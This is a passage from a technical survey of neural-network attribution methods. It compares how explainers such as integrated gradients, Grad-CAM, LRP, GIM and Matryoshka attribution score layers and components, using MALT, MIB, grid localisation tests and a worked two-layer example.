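| Audio | −0.66 | +3.17 |
| Video | +0.69 | −7.02 |
| Text generated so far | +0.12 | +1.36 |
| Prompt | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Biases and start of the prompt | −0.08 | −0.64 |
| Word's logit | +0.06 | −3.30 |

According to MALT, the audio had contributed, but its contribution didn't show in the logit because the video compensated for its removal. The increase for generated text has a simpler cause. The caption still contained words the model had chosen when it had access to the audio and video, so removing the input didn't remove all the information the model had drawn from it.

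Cascone and colleagues then compared the sign of each original score with the sign of the effect on the logit. For video, the signs agreed for 88% to 94% of words in six models and for 59% to 77% in the other three. For audio, agreement was 81% to 91% in three models but only 48% in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, despite a correlation of 0.82 between the scores and the effects. Averaging over both orders of removal, so that audio is also removed after video, raised agreement in that model to 95%. This increase supports the explanation that video had been compensating. It is also better evidence than the shifts in the table, which come from MALT itself and so can't be used to confirm MALT's results.

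In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the same averaging gave only 31% agreement. Replacing the sound with silence and the picture with black frames raised the median logit of the words from 107 to 129, so these replacements are evidently not neutral in this model. The low agreement may therefore reflect the replacements more than the explainer.

### Where facts are stored

A long-running disagreement about depth combines several of these differences. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2022) used integrated gradients to find feed-forward neurons in BERT that helped it fill in facts, such as the capital of a country. Most of these neurons were in the top layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) instead traced factual recall to feed-forward layers in the middle of GPT models. Its method, causal tracing, adds noise to the words that name the subject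 so that the model can no longer recall the fact, then restores internal states from the undisturbed run to see which ones bring the answer back.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether the layer where such results locate a fact is also the best place to change it. They edited the weights of GPT-J at different layers. The choice of layer made a large difference to success, but the tracing result for a given fact was almost no help in predicting which layer would work best for it.

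| | Dai and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Hase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | GPT-2 XL and others | GPT-J |
| Intervention | Raise one neuron from zero to its actual value | Restore clean states in a corrupted run | Rewrite weights |
| Question | Which neurons does the answer depend on? | Which states are enough to recover it? | Where can one change it? |

Gradients and interventions mostly do not conflict here. Dai and colleagues apply integrated gradients to one neuron at a time with a baseline of zero, so their method is effectively a single-neuron ablation. Causal tracing restores states instead of removing them. In the two-copy network, ablating either copy while both are active gives it a score of 0, but restoring either copy when both start at zero returns the output to 1. Ablation and restoration would therefore disagree about this network even if both worked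 perfectly.

The two studies also summarise a layer differently. Dai and colleagues counted neurons above a threshold, so a layer that spreads a fact over many weak neurons contributes little to their profile. Meng and colleagues restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time when tracing feed-forward layers, so their results show the depth of the peak only approximately.

The models also differ. BERT reads a sentence in both directions and fills in a blank. A GPT model reads from left to right, so when it processes a subject's name, it doesn't yet have the later words that specify which fact about the subject is needed. It can retrieve facts in the middle layers at the subject's last token and move them to the end of the sentence later. The middle layers that retrieve the answer and the neurons near the output that help produce it could be two stages of one process. Measuring how much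 of the disagreement comes from the method would require running both methods on the same model, facts and token positions.

An edit can change a model's answer without changing the place where the model stored the original fact. If a middle layer adds 3 units to the logit for "Rome", an edit can make the model say "Paris" by adding 4 units to the logit for "Paris" at some other layer, as long as the residual stream carries them to the output. So although the result of Hase and colleagues rules out using causal tracing to choose where to edit, it doesn't show that tracing misidentified the states that matter in the original run.

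Later work has weakened the idea that facts have a fixed depth. Ikeda and colleagues trained 40-layer models with feed-forward layers in only 10% to 30% of the blocks, and some of these recalled facts better than the standard design, although most other abilities got worse. Where a network stores facts therefore depends partly on where its designers put the feed-forward layers. The late MLPs that push the answer's logit down in Chinchilla also make it harder to draw conclusions from activity in the top layers, because a late neuron with a large effect on a fact may be adjusting the model's confidence instead of supplying the fact.

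## Comparing explainers at the same layer and across layers

Published comparisons often apply explainers at different layers, which makes the task easier for some than for others. Grad-CAM normally scores positions in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, so only the classification head lies between its scores and the output. Gradient×input and integrated gradients usually score pixels, so their gradients pass through the whole network. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) points out that explaining the head alone is much easier, so a cleaner heatmap may be due to the layer rather than the explainer.

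Rao and colleagues compare explainers by applying them all at the same layer. They cut the network in two, treat the lower part as preprocessing, and score its outputs as if they were the network's inputs. They did this at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. Their 2022 paper used VGG11 and ResNet18. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), covers seven networks and adds LRP.

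### Image grids with known wrong answers

The test images are grids of four photographs, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence on its own. For the class shown in one quarter of the grid, the localisation score is

positive scores in that quarter / positive scores in the whole grid

A heatmap spread evenly over the four quarters scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. The test's weakness is that the network may use the other quarters too. If two of the photographs show dogs of different breeds, fur in one may raise the score for the other breed, in which case an explainer that highlights both photographs is faithful.

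Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version, DiFull, to control what can influence the output. They run each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own classification head. The other three photographs have no connection to that head, so any credit they receive for its output is certainly wrong. Two of the four photographs show the same class, which exposes explainers that highlight every instance of a class, even one that isn't connected to the head.

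| Explainer | Ordinary grid, input | Ordinary grid, last layer | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input, integrated gradients | Poor | Good | Near-perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Credits both photographs of the repeated class |
| LRP, positive rule in the convolutional layers | Good | Good | Near-perfect at every layer |
| Occlusion | Weaker | Better | Good at every layer |
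| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Most of Grad-CAM's apparent lead over gradient×input thus comes from the layer at which it is applied. The two localise about equally well at the last layer, and both do badly at the input. The disconnected grid also shows a fault specific to Grad-CAM. The method averages each filter's gradient over all positions before multiplying by the activations, so its maps cannot show which of two similar photographs the head used.

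Even comparisons at the same layer can be unfair. In most of the seven networks, average pooling follows the last convolutional layer and gives every position the same gradient. The plain gradient at that layer therefore can't localise anything, although multiplying it by the activations works well.

Some of the poor results at the input also come from how the metric treats noise. Suppose the correct quarter contains two scores, 5 and −1, and each of the other three quarters contains 3 and −3. The metric ignores negative scores, so the result is 5/14, or 0.36. Averaging the scores within each quarter first leaves 2 in the correct quarter and 0 in the others, which raises the result to 1, the maximum.

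Rao and colleagues found that in VGG19, integrated gradients at the input localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer after they blurred the heatmaps. The blur was 257 pixels wide and each quarter of the grid was 224 pixels wide, so the blurred heatmaps showed little beyond which quarter had the most credit. Blurring didn't help gradient×input in ResNets or in a VGG19 with batch normalisation, which centres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions.

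LRP's good result at the input depends heavily on γ, a parameter that controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. Localisation was poor with γ at 0.01 or below, especially at the input, and good from 0.1 upward. Rao and colleagues explain that favouring positive contributions preserves the signs of the last layer's scores down to the input, so the heatmap over the pixels largely repeats the last layer's result.

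This explanation fits the convergence that Sixt and colleagues observed when a mostly positive rule is used for the convolutional layers. The grid test can't detect such convergence, because it measures only which quarter of the grid gets the credit. Good localisation at the input therefore doesn't show that LRP divided credit correctly inside the convolutional layers.

The disconnected grid has a similar limit, because it can't be used to evaluate how an explainer divides credit within the correct photograph. More importantly for questions of depth, the localisation score compares positions within one layer, so it can't test how an explainer divides credit between layers.

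### Ranking layers against their removal

Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, offers a direct test of whether explainers rank layers correctly. LAYA is an output head that reads every layer instead of only the last one. It converts each layer's representation hᵢ to a common size and adds the results:

Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · gᵢ(hᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the conversion, and the weights αᵢ depend on the image and sum to 1. To measure a layer's contribution, Vessio masks its representation, leaves the rest of the trained model unchanged, and records the drop in the predicted class's probability. The measure of faithfulness is the rank correlation between these drops and an explainer's layer scores.

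The table shows the average correlation over images, with its standard deviation. "Fixed weights" are learned weights that are the same for every image.

| Layer scores | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 3 layers | Objects (CIFAR-10), 3 stages | Paintings, 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×activation | 0.90 ± 0.23 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 0.42 ± 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 ± 0.23 | 0.91 ± 0.20 | 0.43 ± 0.26 |
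| LAYA's own weights | 0.86 ± 0.29 | 0.83 ± 0.24 | 0.36 ± 0.25 |
| Fixed weights | 0.26 ± 0.57 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 0.34 ± 0.27 |
| Random | 0.00 ± 0.71 | 0.01 ± 0.71 | −0.01 ± 0.30 |

The correlations near 0.90 are less impressive than they look, because three layers can be ordered in only six ways. Without ties, the rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. An explainer averages 0.90 if it orders the layers correctly for four images in five and swaps two neighbouring ranks for the fifth.

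On CIFAR-10, fixed weights reach 0.90 even though they are the same for every image. The last stage dominates almost every prediction there, so one order is right for nearly all the images. The clothing result is better evidence for gradients. Fixed weights reach only 0.26 on it, so the right order varies from image to image, and gradients usually produce it.

The third model is a 12-block vision transformer that classifies paintings by style. Correlations with gradients fall to about 0.43, but this fall is a poor measure of how gradients' accuracy changes in deeper networks. LAYA's weights concentrate on four of the 12 blocks, so removing the others probably has little effect, and their order is mostly noise. Vessio also sums the absolute values of each layer's gradient scores, while the measured drops can be negative, so a block that works against the predicted class can get a large score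 when it should rank last.

An explainer that is better at ranking all 12 blocks is not necessarily better at finding the most important one. Integrated gradients had a slightly higher correlation than gradient×activation, but removing its top-ranked block lowered the probability by 0.47 on average, compared with 0.57 for gradient×activation.

Every layer in these experiments feeds LAYA's head directly, and masking one evidently doesn't change what later layers computed from it. The test therefore measures only direct contributions and avoids the hardest part of comparing depths, which is accounting for a layer's effect through later layers. In an ordinary network, an early layer acts mostly through the layers above it, and these results don't show that gradients would rank layers equally well there.

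### How benchmarks score components

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests explainers on ordinary language models, using attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the connections between them. It combines four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, for 12 combinations in all. For each one, the explainer ranks the components, the benchmark keeps the top k, and all the others take their values from a contrasting prompt. Let D(k) be the right answer's lead over the wrong one in logits. The fraction of the model's behaviour that survives is

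F(k) = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(all) − D(0))

The main score is the area under F as the share of components kept grows from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25, because F stays near 0 until half the components are kept and then rises to 1 when all of them are.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the ranking instead of calculating it from one formula. Every component starts with a score of 0. Each training step then does the following:

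1. Draw a random number k of components to keep.
2. Give each component with score s the weight σ(s + c), choosing c so that the weights add up to k.
3. Blend each component's own value with its value from the contrasting prompt according to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores so that the right answer's lead grows.

Because k varies, a single ranking has to work for both small and large selections. The paper proves that one step of plain gradient descent produces, on average, a version of integrated gradients with a different path weighting and a constant shift. Later steps can capture more because they measure each component while the current mask suppresses others.

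These are approximate averages over the 12 combinations for heads and whole blocks. "Exact patching" ranks components by the measured effect of patching each one alone.

| Ranking | Average score |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.29 |
| Exact patching, contrasting value into the original run | 1.14 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
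| Relevance patching | 0.73 |
| Gradient×input | 0.46 |
| Exact patching, original value into the contrasting run | 0.28 |
| Random | 0.27 |

Among methods that need one backward pass per prompt, the attention rules make the biggest difference. Relevance patching and AttnLRP have otherwise similar rules, but only relevance patching freezes the attention weights. Letting ordinary gradients through to the queries and keys raises relevance patching's score only from 0.73 to 0.85. Most of AttnLRP's lead over relevance patching comes from also applying the half rule to the products inside attention.

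The number of steps also matters. Integrated gradients improves from 0.82 to 1.29 when the steps increase from five to ten, but does not improve further with 30. A comparison using only five steps would have badly underrated the method.

### Why GIM can rank above exact patching

GIM scores higher than exact patching in either direction, even though exact patching measures each component's effect without estimation error. This is possible because the benchmark measures how well a ranking selects groups of components, and a component's effect on its own is an imperfect guide to its value in a group.

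A good result on this benchmark therefore doesn't imply that GIM accurately estimates the effect of patching a single head. Zhang and Wang compare corrections to attribution patching, including GIM, by how well they estimate that effect. An explainer designed to credit redundant components should do badly by this standard.

Whether GIM's change to the backward pass makes the explainer better or worse depends on the target, as the attention head with two equally useful positions from the section on softmax attention shows. GIM's softmax temperature raised the credit for attending to one of them from the ordinary gradient's 0.0017 to 0.019. Leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing one position, gave 0.003, so the ordinary gradient is close and GIM's score is about six times too high. Shapley sharing, which assigns each position a fair share of the joint effect, gave 0.498, so both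 scores are far too low, but GIM's is closer.

Zhang and Wang offer another reason to expect errors from GIM. They group it with repairs that account only for the nonlinearity at the patched component and miss how the rest of the network responds. This description doesn't fit GIM well, because GIM changes the backward pass through every softmax between the component and the output. The difference in targets seems the more important explanation.

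The choice of components matters too. On MIB, Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that weak gradient methods differed from theirs mainly on feed-forward blocks, and much less on attention heads. An experiment on heads alone therefore omits the components for which a better backward rule seems to help most. Edin and colleagues' own tests of GIM instead measure the joint effects of groups of units within a layer.

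### Components, connections and depth profiles

MIB also has a version that scores edges instead of components. An edge connects one component's output to the input of one later component. Removing a head takes its output away from every later component, while cutting an edge takes it away from only one.

Suppose a head raises the answer's lead by 3 through one later layer and lowers it by 2 through another, and the rest of the model contributes 1, so the full model's lead is 2. If components are scored, the head scores 1, and a selection must keep or remove the whole head. Scoring edges instead lets a selection keep the helpful connection and cut the harmful one, which gives a lead of 4. If the lead with everything removed is 0, F is then 2, or twice the full model's behaviour.

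This helps explain the very high scores on the edge leaderboard. At the time of the paper, Matryoshka attribution led with 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. Such scores mean that the selected connections favour the right answer far more strongly than the intact model does. The test questions were hidden, so the method had not memorised them. But it had trained to maximise the right answer's lead, which is also the measure that decides the ranking.

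Explainers rank differently on other measures. Arora, Acharya and colleagues introduce compactness, the share of prompts on which the right answer still beats the wrong one, averaged over selection sizes on a logarithmic scale. This gives small selections more weight and doesn't reward exaggeration. For edges, integrated gradients averaged 0.93 on the validation set, compared with 0.83 for standard Matryoshka attribution, although Matryoshka attribution's main score was about four times as high. Training it more often with small selections improved its compactness but lowered its main score.

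An earlier comparison, from January 2026, used the average distance of F from 1, so overshooting counted as an error. Arora and colleagues, whose study of individual neurons was discussed earlier, tested relevance patching on the edges of Llama 3.1. Its average error was 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking. They call relevance patching the best method on the benchmark because it came first on three of the five tasks, but ordinary attribution patching also averaged 0.08. Switching from edges to whole components made a much larger difference than switching between these two methods, raising the error of attribution patching from 0.08 to 0.45.

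Relevance patching does very well on neurons, ties with the ordinary gradient on Llama's edges, and falls well behind AttnLRP on heads and blocks, so explainers can't be ranked for all three on a single leaderboard.

The unit can also change the apparent importance of early and late layers. Arora and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement and counted how many of the highest-scored units lay in each layer. These are the profiles for four kinds of unit:

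| Units scored | Where the highest scores lie |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | Spread fairly evenly over the layers |
| Numbers that feed-forward blocks write to the stream | Highly concentrated in the last two layers |
| Numbers in the residual stream | Somewhat more in later layers |
| Numbers that attention blocks write to the stream | Uneven, with a few layers standing out |

Although the model, task and explainer were the same each time, a researcher who scored feed-forward outputs would conclude that most of the contribution comes from the last two layers, while one who scored the neurons behind those outputs would find contributions throughout the network. Neither profile measures each layer's total contribution, because counting top-scored units also favours layers that concentrate their credit on a few units.

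### Replacement values

On MIB, the score for exact patching depends heavily on the direction of the intervention. Putting the contrasting value into the original run gives a ranking that scores 1.14, well above gradient×input. Restoring the original value in the contrasting run gives 0.28, about the same as chance. This is probably because most components can't restore the answer alone, as they need others that still carry values from the contrasting prompt. Similarly, restoring only h₂ in the first section's small network had no effect because h₂ couldn't clear the threshold by itself.

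The reference value also affects gradient methods. On Llama's edges, attribution patching had an average error of 0.15 with mean activations as the reference and 0.08 with a contrasting prompt. The difference was large on the easier set of science questions (0.28 versus 0.11) but small on the harder set (0.20 versus 0.18), so a fixed correction for the choice of reference would not work.

Some conclusions hold when the replacement changes. In the experiments on subject–verb agreement without contrasting prompts, Arora and colleagues evaluated their selections with both mean and zero ablation. Relevance patching beat integrated gradients under both, and neurons gave smaller selections than feed-forward outputs. Testing a second replacement takes little effort, and a result that holds under both is more reliable.

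### Explainers that choose their layers

Some explainers leave out the first few layers of a network, or combine the layers that score best on a validation set. This can improve the heatmap, since the early layers may add more noise than information about position. But the evaluation is circular if it uses the same measure that was used to select the layers.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose an explainer has a true score of 0.50 at each of a network's 12 layers, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 12 will score about 0.58 on average. Searching combinations as well makes a high score by chance even more likely, since there are 220 ways to pick three layers and 4,095 ways to pick any number of them. The chosen layers would score about 0.50 if measured again on new images.

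Testing on new images doesn't remove a bias in the measure itself. Localisation improves toward the last layer for Grad-CAM, gradient×input and integrated gradients in all seven networks that Rao and colleagues tested. A search guided by localisation would therefore tend to choose late layers on any set of images. Late layers may suit a user who wants a clear heatmap, but choosing them this way isn't evidence that the network's important computation happens there. Skipping early layers also leaves them without scores, so the explainer can't measure their share of the credit.

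A fairer test evaluates the selected layers on new inputs with a measure that was not used to select them. For example, if the layers were selected for their localisation scores, one could remove the highlighted regions and measure how the output changes. The comparison should also allow the same choice of layers for every explainer. Otherwise, one explainer's best result from 12 layers is compared with other explainers' results from a single layer.

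### A worked comparison of two layers

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether layer 3 or layer 20 contributes more to an answer. In this example each layer has two heads that matter, A and B in layer 3 and C and D in layer 20, and the answer's lead is

y = 4 · max(a, b) + 2c + d

Each letter is 1 if that head keeps its original value and 0 if it takes its value from a reference prompt. The original run gives y = 7 and the reference run gives 0. A and B are interchangeable, so either one can supply the full 4 units.

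Explainer P gives the heads scores of 0, 0, 2 and 1, while Explainer Q gives them 2, 2, 2 and 1.

1. **Use the same units.** Both explainers should score attention heads, and both layers should contribute all their heads. Comparing heads in one layer with neurons in another would mix up importance with the way each layer divides its work.

2. **Use the same reference.** The scores and the ablations should both measure the change from the same reference prompt. If P used that prompt and Q used zeros, they would be answering different questions, and a disagreement would not show that either was wrong.

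3. **Normalise to suit the question.** To compare heads within a layer, divide each score by the layer's total. Q then gives A and B half each, and gives C two thirds and D one third. To compare the layers, divide everything by the same number, such as the total change of 7. Q assigns 57% to layer 3 and 43% to layer 20. P assigns 0% and 43%, and the missing 57% is a warning that its scores leave something out. Normalising each layer to 100% before comparing them would make every layer look equally important.

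4. **Check ranks and sizes separately.** The rank correlation within each layer shows whether the explainer finds the right heads. For sizes, compare the estimated and measured effects in each layer, since an explainer with perfect rankings can still overrate a whole layer.

5. **Add controls.** Random scores show what the measure gives for no information. One fixed ranking for all prompts is a harder control, and the CIFAR-10 result shows why it is needed. Learned explainers also need several training runs. On the hardest multiple-choice task with Llama, one run of Matryoshka attribution scored 2.99, but the average of three was 2.50.

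6. **Replace heads in groups.** Separate ablations give 0, 0, 2 and 1, so P looks perfect and Q looks wrong about A and B. Replacing two heads at a time gives a different picture:

| Heads replaced | Drop in y | P's scores, summed | Q's scores, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (all of layer 3) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C and D (all of layer 20) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A and D | 1 | 1 | 3 |
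| B and C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B and D | 1 | 1 | 3 |

P is exact for five of the six pairs, and its average error is 0.67, compared with 1.33 for Q. P could therefore score better on a test that uses random pairs. But P is wrong about the pair that makes up layer 3, so it ranks layer 20 above layer 3, even though replacing all of layer 3 does more damage. Q is right about both layers, although it is wrong about every pair that takes one head from each.

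The groups therefore have to match the question. To compare layers, the researcher should replace all of a layer's heads together, and also replace smaller groups to check how the explainer divides credit within the layer. In this example the two layers' effects add up to 7, but in a real residual network they usually overlap, so the researcher should also replace both layers at once. Zhang and Wang note that corrections for single patches leave out such interactions, and that the number of Hessian products needed to calculate them all grows with the square of the number of components. Replacing a few well-chosen groups takes one forward pass per group and prompt.
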